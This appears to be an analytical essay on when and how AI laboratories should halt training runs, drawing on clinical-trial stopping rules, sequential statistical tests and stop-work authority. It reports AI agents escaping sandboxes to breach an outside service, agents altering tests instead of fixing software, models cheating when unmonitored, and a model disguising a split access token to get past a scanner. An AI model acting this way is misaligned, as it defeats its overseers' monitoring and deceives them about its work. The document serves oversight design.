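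The newsletter Transformer titled its account of the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses*. The strength of that criticism depends on how often the exception would apply. If the few months that Amodei sees between leading American companies do not count as a significant lead, Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause. The condition would also depend on how close competitors are, even though a model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a competitor is close behind.

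Anthropic still paused training twice in 2026 after the rewrite. But the company chose the grounds and length of those pauses itself, and outsiders had no published rule for judging whether it should have paused earlier or for longer.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical line

OpenAI had kept its halting clause, and within days of the Hugging Face disclosure people were arguing over whether it applied. In July 2026, several AI safety specialists told Nolan that the models behind the breach appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). If so, OpenAI should have halted their development.

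Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models would meet the threshold on a plain reading. They had worked independently over a weekend, tried several routes into Hugging Face and combined multiple zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, reached a similar view and asked whether OpenAI disputed it.

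But Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first way to reach the threshold requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" that work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is unclear whether "all severity levels" requires an example of every kind, including attacks that give deep control of a computer's operating system. The framework also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or list which ones count as hardened or critical. The second way requires a novel attack planned from only a high-level goal. OpenAI could dispute whether the strategy was new and whether a cybersecurity test amounts to such a goal.

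OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said a thorough review was under way and promised a technical report. On September 1 OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not put the July models in that category. It explained the decision by describing a model that could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. That summary does not mention severity levels. By this looser standard, the case for classifying the July models as Critical looks stronger, though the word "many" still leaves room for doubt.

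A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use of such models. OpenAI argued that these applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The framework mentions that ability in its description of the risk but does not make it a condition in the list of safeguards. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI, which wanted to use the model, decided which one to follow.

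OpenAI could have settled the July question with a rule that counted any plausible case as crossing the threshold until evaluators ruled it out. It could also have written a narrower threshold, such as working exploits in three systems from a fixed list of ten. That threshold would be partly arbitrary, and a dangerous model could fall just short of it. But people could check whether a model had met it, and they could debate where to set it before they knew which model it would stop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, already asks companies to define measurable risk tiers.

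OpenAI has since proposed a more measurable basis for thresholds. In an essay on November 30, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces of text that actually come next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

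A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

Perplexity is precise, but it measures danger only indirectly. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An agent's skill at hacking depends partly on reinforcement learning and on its tools, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks. Perplexity might work as a signal to stop and run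 more direct tests, but it would be a poor reason to skip them.

### Planned stopping points

Some stops need no sign of trouble. People put them in the schedule so that evidence has time to arrive before the next step.

Clinical researchers learned the value of this from TGN1412, an antibody first given to people in March 2006. At a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave six healthy men the drug and two others a placebo, dosing the volunteers about ten minutes apart. Within about ninety minutes, the men who had received the drug were having a violent immune reaction. All six later had organ failure, but they survived. The first man's reaction came too late to protect the others, because all six had been dosed before anyone understood what was happening.

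Later that year, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended that researchers give new drugs to one volunteer at a time and observe each for a suitable period before dosing the next. European guidance adopted staggered dosing in 2007. The gap between doses has to be longer than the reaction takes to appear, so ten minutes did not protect volunteers from a reaction that took an hour or more to become clear.

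An AI laboratory can stagger a run by starting with few agents or few permissions and adding more after a review. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should also be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, although it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. If OpenAI made this a rule, a missing document would be enough to hold a run.

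Anthropic's new waiting period applies the idea to a whole generation of models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants to keep each model from immediately starting work on its successor, in case the process accelerates beyond control. Earlier in November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

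The wait restricts only the use of a model to make the next one more capable. Testing the model or using it to find security flaws would appear to be exempt. The boundary will be hard to draw, because an AI that fixes faults in training software may make the software both safer and faster.

In the same essay, Amodei proposes speed limits as part of future legislation and recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He may be asking for more than his company is doing alone because a law would bind competitors too. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

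The difference could be large. Suppose a company produced a new model every 120 days and each wait delayed the next model by the full length of the wait. A 14-day wait would then add about 12 per cent to the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

A longer waiting period might also reveal more trouble. In the Hugging Face case, 23 days passed between June 26, when agents held administrator rights on an internal OpenAI server, and July 19, when the company began to stop the runs. If a problem took that long to recognise, Anthropic's 14-day wait would already have ended, but the one Amodei wants in law would not. A single case from an evaluation cannot settle the right number of days, though it does suggest that 14 is short. The reported rule also doesn't list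 any finding that would extend the wait, so its value as a check on a dangerous model depends on Anthropic deciding to intervene before the two weeks are over.

### A stop sheet for an invented run

The following example is invented. A laboratory plans a 20-day reinforcement learning run in which 500 agents practise repairing software. Each agent has its own sandbox without internet access and takes about 30 actions an hour. The laboratory runs 5 agents on day 1, 50 on days 2 to 4, and all 500 from day 5. It pauses the run for tests at the end of days 1, 4, 10 and 15, and the run clock stops during every pause.

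The head of research signs this sheet before launch. Nobody may loosen a condition while the run is under way.

| Trigger | Observation | Threshold and time window | Who decides | Default action | If the measurement is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tasks solved from a reserved set of 40 hacking tasks | 10 or more at any planned stop | Head of evaluations, within 24 hours | Keep the run paused | Treat the threshold as reached |
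| Unauthorised action | Use of a password, account or message channel outside the permitted list | One alert that nobody has shown to be false within 30 minutes | Security lead on call | Suspend that agent at once; pause all agents after 30 minutes | Treat the alert as true |
| Loss of containment | Connection from a sandbox to an address outside the test network | One, at any time | Automatic system | Halt all agents and close the network | Treat five minutes without network logs as a connection |
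| Loss of monitoring | Share of agents' actions that reach the monitor | Below 99 per cent over 10 minutes, or none for 2 minutes | Automatic system | Pause all agents | Count missing data as zero |
| Time and compute | Total hours worked by all agents | 2 per cent above plan on any day; 195,720 hours in total; end of day 20 | Automatic system | Pause if above plan; end the run at either final limit | Use the higher reading |
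| Anything unforeseen | Worrying behaviour that the sheet does not cover | One report from anyone on the team | Run leader, within 30 minutes | Pause all agents | Pause all agents |

The time windows are based on the speed of the run. At full strength, the agents take 15,000 actions an hour, or 250 a minute. Two minutes without monitoring means about 500 unseen actions, and thirty minutes of discussion allows 7,500 more. That many may be acceptable while staff investigate one suspended agent inside a sound sandbox, but it is too many once something has reached the outside world, so the containment condition has no discussion period.

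The limit on agent-hours controls the bill and also provides a warning. If the total runs ahead of the plan, somebody or something may have started extra agents. The planned total is 195,720 agent-hours, made up of 120 on day 1, 3,600 over days 2 to 4, and 192,000 over the remaining 16 days. Starting with all 500 agents would have given 240,000 hours, so the staggered launch reduces the work the laboratory could have done in 20 days by about 18 per cent.

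False alarms can also pause the run. The agents will take almost 5.9 million actions over the whole run. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in 100,000, the security lead will receive about 59 false alerts. If staff miss the deadline for clearing a tenth of them, the whole run will pause unnecessarily about six times. The laboratory can accept those pauses, improve the monitor or put more people on call. A longer discussion period would also reduce the number of pauses, but it would give a real attacker more time.

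The staggered launch will catch some problems better than others. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance per day of trying to break out. The chance of seeing at least one attempt is about 5 per cent on day 1, with five agents, and about 78 per cent over the next three days, with fifty. A common fault will probably appear before the laboratory starts the other 450 agents, but a rarer one may not. The assumption of independence also fails if agents work together, and the ExploitGym agents shared a message board. Behaviour that depends on hundreds of agents exchanging information might not begin until after day 5, which is partly why there are later tests on days 10 and 15.

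## Statistical stopping rules for accumulating evidence

The stop sheet for the invented run schedules tests after days 1, 4, 10 and 15. With another test at the end of day 20, the laboratory would examine the same growing record five times. For some conditions on the sheet, a single observation is enough to trigger a stop. Others might concern behaviour that even an acceptable model shows occasionally, so the laboratory has to judge whether it is happening too often. Clinical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because patients' results arrive over years and a treatment can prove harmful, or clearly better, long before the planned end of a trial.

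### Why repeated looks mislead

A typical trial compares patients on a new treatment with patients on a placebo or an older treatment. Statisticians start from the null hypothesis, that the treatment makes no difference, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one they see. That probability is the p-value. By convention, a p-value below 5 per cent counts as significant, so a single test of a treatment that makes no difference gives a false alarm one time in twenty.

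If researchers test five times as the data grow and stop at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 14 per cent. Five separate experiments would give 23 per cent, but the rate is lower here because each test includes all the earlier data. Ten tests give about 19 per cent, and someone who kept testing indefinitely would eventually find a significant result in pure noise.

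Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect, in which both groups had a 30 per cent chance of success. With 143 patients in each group, one had 45 successes and the other 29, which gave a p-value of 0.042. The difference had not been significant with 142 patients in each group. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were about two and a half times as large and the p-value was 0.212. A team using the 5 per cent threshold at every planned look would have stopped the trial a fifth of the way through.

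### Boundaries for a fixed number of looks

The usual remedy is to demand a smaller p-value at each look, so that the false alarm rate over the whole trial stays near 5 per cent. These are the three best-known sets of thresholds for five equally spaced looks:

| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
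| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

The rules can be written in terms of Z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, Pocock's rule stops the trial when Z passes a constant, while the O'Brien–Fleming limit is a constant divided by the square root of the information gathered so far. For five looks, Pocock's constant is 2.413, and the O'Brien–Fleming limit at look k is 2.040 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. The Haybittle–Peto rule keeps the ordinary threshold for the final test. Its five p-value thresholds add up to 5.4 per cent, so its total false alarm rate cannot exceed that.

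Clinical trials often use O'Brien–Fleming limits because results from a few early patients are a poor basis for changing medical practice. That reasoning is much weaker for a hazardous AI run. A halt is least disruptive at the first look, but O'Brien–Fleming limits will rarely trigger one then because they require a result that chance would produce only five times in a million. Pocock's limit, which is the same at every look, is better suited to monitoring for harm. The laboratory could also accept a false-alarm rate above 5 per cent.

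The looks in the invented run are also far from equally spaced. After day 1 the agents have done 0.06 per cent of the planned work, and after day 4 only 1.9 per cent. Alpha spending deals with uneven looks. Researchers write a function beforehand that sets how much of the permitted false alarm rate, called alpha, they may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. A look planned for the halfway point can then happen when 53 per cent of the data is in. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* adds that researchers can even change the number of looks during the trial, provided they specified the function first.

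Ciolino and colleagues give the example of a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal in stroke patients. The investigators planned to enrol 690 patients and first analysed the data when 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up. The threshold for stopping at that analysis was a one-sided p-value of 0.0125. The result was 0.004, so they stopped enrolment. By then 221 patients had enrolled, and including all of them hardly changed the estimate.

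A function that spends error probability in proportion to the data would leave the invented run almost none for the looks on days 1 and 4, which the staggered launch is meant to provide. The laboratory could instead spend one percentage point at each of its five looks. It would lose some sensitivity later, when it has more than enough data.

Trials also stop for futility, when continuing is unlikely to produce a significant result. Researchers often estimate the chance of success from the data so far and consider stopping if it is below 10 or 20 per cent. SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after stroke, was planned for 1,400 patients but stopped at 1,151, after its fourth interim analysis. About 21 per cent of patients in each group had a good outcome.

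Stopping for futility doesn't raise the false alarm rate, but it does raise the chance of missing a real effect. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* warns that trials stopped this way can substantially understate the effect. An AI safety test stopped for futility could therefore miss a real danger. A laboratory that ends an evaluation early because nothing has turned up saves computing power but gets a weaker finding, so it should record the result as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

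### A trial that stopped for harm

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran a trial of oestrogen plus progestin, which many doctors believed would protect women from heart disease after the menopause. Between 1993 and 1998, 40 clinical centres recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 received the hormones and 8,102 a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports that the trial stopped after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up instead of the planned 8.5.

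*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the stopping limits were set. Statisticians invented sets of interim results and asked members of the trial's independent monitoring board whether they would stop in each case. The resulting plan had 15 half-yearly analyses with O'Brien–Fleming limits. It allowed a 10 per cent false alarm rate for harm but only 5 per cent for benefit, because the volunteers were apparently healthy and the board wanted to protect them. The board would consider stopping for harm only if results for any one disease crossed their limit and a "global index", which counted each woman's first serious event, also pointed towards harm.

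At the tenth analysis, with data up to February 28, 2002, the Z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, past the limit of −2.32 (negative values mean harm). The global index was −1.62, also past its limit of −1.0. The board was not due to meet for about eight weeks, so the statisticians ran an extra analysis with data to the end of April. The breast cancer score had weakened to −2.92 but was still past the limit. On May 31 the board recommended stopping, and the director of the sponsoring institute, who was at the meeting, accepted. NIH announced the decision publicly on July 9 in *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002).

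By the end of April, 166 women on hormones and 124 on placebo had developed invasive breast cancer, a rate of 38 cases against 30 per 10,000 women per year. Every 10,000 women on hormones also had 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots in the lungs each year than those on placebo, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The extra risk to any one woman was small, but these women were taking the pills to stay well, and on balance the pills were slightly harming their health.

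The planners expected the hormones to take years to act, so their main statistic gave early events little weight. For cancer, the weight rose from zero to full over ten years. The weighting obscured a real early rise in heart disease, and after another trial reported a similar rise in 1998, the board asked to see unweighted figures as well. For breast cancer, the weighting strengthened the evidence of harm. The unweighted score in February 2002 was only −2.05, which would not have crossed the limit. Some critics doubted the finding largely because the published estimate, which was also unweighted, was a 26 per cent increase with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 59 per cent. Longer follow-up has supported the board. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* gives the increase as 28 per cent, with an interval from 11 to 48 per cent.

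If the planners had not fixed the statistic in advance, people on either side could have picked whichever one gave the answer they wanted. Even so, the limits alone did not determine whether a trial stopped. In a companion trial of oestrogen without progestin, strokes approached their limit but never crossed it, and in late 2003 the board could not agree on what to do. The institute convened a separate committee and stopped that trial in February 2004.

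### Whether early stops exaggerate

Researchers who stop an experiment when its results are extreme have probably stopped at a chance high, and so overestimate the effect. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that were not. On average, the relative risk (the risk in treated patients divided by the risk in the others) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the rest. If the other trials showed a treatment cutting risk by 20 per cent, the stopped ones would typically show a cut of 43 per cent. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule did not eliminate it.

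Several statisticians thought it was unfair to compare trials that stopped early with trials that did not. In the letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that a trial's own results decide whether it stops early, so sorting trials this way is like moving patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards and then measuring the treatment's effect. In the same exchange, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that estimates from trials with stopping rules have negligible bias overall, and that leaving the stopped trials out of an average would introduce bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate the benefit, but wanted researchers to correct the estimate rather than keep patients on a worse treatment.

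Bassler's group answered with a second comparison, against all the trials including the stopped ones. The ratio was then 0.85, a smaller exaggeration.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A stopping rule can have little effect on the average across all trials and still make the result of a trial that stopped early misleading. Readers can allow for this only if they know the rule, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines. A laboratory that halts a run because of a burst of violations needs to make the same allowance, because the violation rate measured at the halt is probably too high.

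### A sequential test for the invented run

An AI laboratory can update its evidence after every trajectory (one agent's complete attempt at one task) instead of waiting for a scheduled analysis. Abraham Wald described a suitable method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that researchers rarely used it in clinical trials because the test may never reach a decision when the truth lies between the two hypotheses it compares.

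In the invented run, let a violation be an agent altering the tests that mark its repairs instead of fixing the software. The laboratory will tolerate 1 violation per 1,000 trajectories and considers 5 per 1,000 unacceptable. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of halting a run at the tolerable rate, and the same chance of passing one at the unacceptable rate. The score starts at zero and changes as follows:

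- A violation adds ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609.
- A clean trajectory subtracts 0.00401, because ln(0.995/0.999) = −0.00401.
- The run halts at ln(0.95/0.05) = +2.944, and the laboratory accepts it at −2.944.

The score is the natural logarithm of the record's probability at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the tolerable rate. A score of +2.944 means the record is 19 times as probable at the unacceptable rate.

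The laboratory halts the run if it finds two violations within the first 70 trajectories or three within the first 472. It accepts the run after 734 trajectories with no violations, or after 1,137 with one. A run with the tolerable violation rate has a 48 per cent chance of being accepted at 734 trajectories, and a run with the unacceptable rate has a chance of about 2.5 per cent.

If each attempt takes two hours, the five agents produce 60 trajectories on day 1, and the fifty agents produce 600 on each of the next three days. The earliest acceptance would come early on day 3. The test will usually reach a verdict before the other 450 agents start on day 5, so the laboratory could make acceptance a condition for starting them. It also has to decide in advance what to do if there is no verdict by then, which can happen when the violation rate is about 2.5 per 1,000 and the score drifts neither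 up nor down. Keeping the run at fifty agents would be the cautious choice.

The exaggeration that Bassler's group measured appears here too. A run that halts after two violations in 70 trajectories has an apparent rate of 29 per 1,000, almost six times the unacceptable rate. If the true rate was 5 per 1,000 all along, engineers who make a useless repair and restart the run will probably see the rate fall by more than 80 per cent, and may well credit the repair.

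### Tests that allow a look at any moment

Boundaries such as Pocock's guarantee their error rate only if researchers keep to the plan. A laboratory may depart from it because an executive asks for an extra look at the data or a budget cut ends the run early. Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee however often researchers look and whatever their reason for stopping. Most use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as a bettor's winnings from wagering against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence that it is false.

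For the invented run, the null hypothesis is that violations occur at the tolerable rate. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. Each violation multiplies the stake by 5, and each clean trajectory multiplies it by about 0.996. The game is fair because the average multiplier under the null hypothesis is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996, which is about 1. The chance of ever turning 1 into 20 in a fair game is at most one in twenty, so the laboratory can halt whenever the stake reaches 20 and keep its false alarm rate to at most 5 per cent. Two violations within the first 57 trajectories would be enough to halt the run. *CITE* uses the same kind of bet as a score to certify a language model's most common answer.

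*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this bet is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis. Without that limit, a laboratory can use the bet to halt a run but never to pass one. To pass runs, it needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the rate is 5 per 1,000 or more. The value of that bet reaches 20 after 747 clean trajectories in a row.

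E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values is another e-value, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains, while combining p-values generally requires special corrections. A laboratory with three monitors watching the same agents could therefore average their e-values, even though the monitors will often react to the same events.

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to AI. *E-valuator* (2025) uses them with verifiers, programs that score an agent's work after each step, to judge an attempt before it ends. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon different betting methods allow an evaluation to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with auditors who choose each test based on the last one. Ordinary tests work poorly here because the auditor is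 deliberately looking for failures, but e-values can control the false alarm rate even when the auditor's sampling method is unknown. No laboratory has yet publicly reported halting a hazardous run because of such a test.

### What changes when the subject is an AI model

Unlike the pill in the hormone trial, which stayed the same throughout, a model in training changes with every update, so evidence from day 2 concerns a slightly different model from the one running on day 12. Under Wald's test, a long clean record also lowers the score, so it takes more violations to trigger a halt. If the model learned to cheat after 700 clean trajectories, when the score is about −2.8, four violations in quick succession would be needed to stop the run instead of two.

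A standard remedy is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which never lets the score fall below zero. Earlier good behaviour therefore can't offset later bad behaviour, and monitoring continues for as long as the run does. However, false alarms are more frequent. With the same numbers, a run at the tolerable rate would halt about once in every 11,000 trajectories, or roughly every two days once all 500 agents are working. If the rate jumped to 5 per 1,000, the chart would detect the change after about 620 trajectories on average, or two and a half hours.

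Violations by different agents can also share a cause, because the agents run on the same weights and attempt the same tasks. One badly written task might provoke fifty violations that amount to a single discovery. Overcounting clean trajectories is more dangerous than overcounting violations. Suppose the agents attempt each task 50 times, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task. The usual correction divides the number of trajectories by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so 734 clean trajectories provide about as much information as 124 independent ones. A run at the unacceptable rate would produce 124 clean independent trajectories more than half the time. The laboratory can reduce this problem by using more varied tasks or by scoring each group of related attempts as one observation.

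The hormone trial's monitors could judge 166 cancers too many because the rate among 8,102 women on placebo showed how many to expect. An AI run often has no such comparison, and the tolerable rate of 1 per 1,000 is somebody's judgement. A laboratory could make a control group by giving the same tasks to an earlier model whose behaviour it already accepts. This takes computing power and works only for tasks the earlier model can attempt, but it would show whether a rise in violations comes from the new model or from a change in the tasks.

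No statistical correction helps if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. All these methods account for chance in the sample, but they assume that the monitor sees how the model really behaves. A model that cheats only when it detects no monitoring could produce 7,000 clean trajectories as easily as 700. The monitor can also miss violations. If it catches half of them, a run with a true rate of 5 per 1,000 will appear to have a rate of 2.5 per 1,000, which is almost exactly the rate at which Wald's score on average neither rises nor falls. The laboratory can plant known violations to measure how many the monitor catches, but planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

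### Events that should stop a run at once

The monitoring board needed statistics because women also get breast cancer without taking hormones, so no single case could show that the pills were to blame. Altering a test file may be similar, since even a decent model does it occasionally. But an agent in a sealed sandbox should never connect to the outside world. If the acceptable rate is zero, the first violation makes the ratio in Wald's test infinite, and the run halts.

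A single event should also be enough to stop an experiment if it causes irreversible harm, such as an agent copying its weights to an outside server or attacking another organisation's system. Waiting for a second case to be sure of the rate would mean letting the experiment continue after the first.

A clean record cannot rule such events out either. If n independent trajectories contain no events, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which for 734 trajectories is about 4 per 1,000. By this method, the laboratory would need three million clean trajectories to show that breakouts happen less than once in a million attempts, and running them would take all 500 agents about 500 days.

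## Stop authority for staff and automatic monitors

A stop condition has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. When hundreds of agents work through the night, an automatic monitor will often detect a problem first, followed by an on-call engineer. Rules need to specify beforehand what each may stop. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 is probably the most detailed public attempt by an AI laboratory to do this.

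### The thirty-minute rule

The monitoring system checks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. After a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have thirty minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to continue. An engineer who is still unsure after half an hour should pause the run. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same engineer could let the run continue while waiting for more evidence.

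The August rule also extended OpenAI's monitoring to tool-using training and evaluations from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards. The Hugging Face breach had begun in cyber evaluations where the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not switched on. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only "most" workloads for a broader group of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still monitors every run with a model between Sol and Astra.

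OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the cost of the inference it covers. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. The overhead would be 2 per cent of total compute if monitored inference made up a tenth of that total, and 10 per cent if it made up half. Idle chips during a pause and staff on call at night cost extra.

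The published text does not specify who makes the final decision. If any of the three teams can order a pause alone, a disagreement leads to a pause. If all three must agree, any team could block a pause, including the research team, whose schedule is at stake. The requirement to "conclusively determine" that an alert is false favours the first reading, because the teams have hardly done that if one of them still takes the alert seriously. But OpenAI does not state this explicitly, and "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause". In November, OpenAI added that its safety advisers and a board committee may review whether protections are adequate at each stage of development. That review is optional, and a committee is unlikely to resolve a dispute within half an hour.

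The thirty-minute deadline also applies only if the monitor grades the alert correctly, so a team could follow the rule exactly and still miss an agent that had reached an outside service. After an agent got online on September 20, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had not rated all of them as severely as the company expected. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that some alerts had been misread. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had already left the sandbox.

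On September 20, a reviewer began work three minutes after the alert, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The limit was half an hour if the alert had the highest priority. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failed automatic shutdown left people confused. They may have assumed that nothing was wrong because the run hadn't stopped automatically. An automatic stop can make people slower to intervene unless they know that their duty to stop the run doesn't depend on it.

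OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening, and in November it introduced Control Room, its central service for stopping research jobs. Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It is unclear whether researchers may stop any job or only their own. OpenAI has not published how often staff or monitors use the service, or how many stops were false alarms.

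The best evidence for the new arrangement is a replay of the July incident. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have sent an alert about thirty minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than thirty hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even after another half-hour for discussion, staff would have had more than a day left before the break-in. No outsider has published a check of this result, and a replay can test only the alert, not what the people on call would have done. On June 27, they received a warning about the same evaluation and let it continue.

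### A monitor that pauses first

OpenAI uses a different arrangement for staff who work with its long-running model. A monitor follows the whole session, and if the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can immediately pause the session and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and may tell the model to continue if the alarm was false.

Here the session is paused before any discussion and waits for its user, whereas a training run under the August rule can continue while three teams investigate. This difference makes sense because a mistaken pause interrupts one person's work, but a mistaken halt to a training run can idle thousands of chips.

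Letting the user decide on the restart is the weakness, because the user asked for the task, probably wants it finished, and may know little about security. In one case, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. An attentive user could have stopped it, but a hurried one might have been pleased to see the obstacle gone. A laboratory could let users dismiss minor alarms and require a second person's approval for anything that involves passwords or outside systems.

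Frequent pauses may also teach users to resume without looking. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI gave no figures for how often users resumed or how often they were right to. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which timed out before it took effect.

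### Whether any company framework covers a running model

Perez says that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a running model. OpenAI's two arrangements seem to contradict him, because both are meant to stop running models. Timing doesn't explain the conflict, since his paper is dated October 4, 2026, after OpenAI had published both arrangements, though before it announced Control Room.

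His claim is more accurate about frameworks than about practice. The thirty-minute rule comes from a company post that describes "our current implementation", and the session monitor is a feature of an internal tool. Neither is part of the Preparedness Framework, so the company could lengthen the deadline or remove the monitor without amending the framework.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, which would presumably include any training run in progress. But that clause is about deciding a model's future after people have assessed its capabilities. It does not cover what an on-call engineer should do about an agent that is using a stolen password. The August rule covers the evidence and part of the authority, but not records or restarts, so it is only a partial exception to Perez's claim, even if it counts as a framework.

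### Stop-work authority in other workplaces

Other hazardous industries let people far down the hierarchy stop work. Contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's laboratories and nuclear sites, and the department's worker safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, gives the contractors' workers two rights. They may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is too little time to report the hazard in the usual way. They may also stop work when they discover that it exposes employees to imminent danger or another serious hazard. Employers may not punish workers for using either right, but workers must use the power to stop work in a "justifiable and responsible manner".

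Each contractor's safety programme, which the department approves, determines what happens next. Typically, the worker tells everyone involved to stop and informs a supervisor, who works with safety staff to deal with the hazard before allowing work to restart. The department's contracting officer can separately order a contractor to stop, and has discretion over when work resumes.

The federal rule for offshore oil and gas, 30 CFR 250.1930, is more explicit about the restart. Anyone on a platform may call a stop when there is imminent danger, and those who receive the call must comply immediately. The person in charge of the activity makes sure the activity ends in an orderly way. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides the danger is absent or has passed, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

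The power to stop an experiment is broader than the power to restart it because a needless stop usually wastes some time, while a premature restart can expose people to the original danger after the person who noticed it has been overruled.

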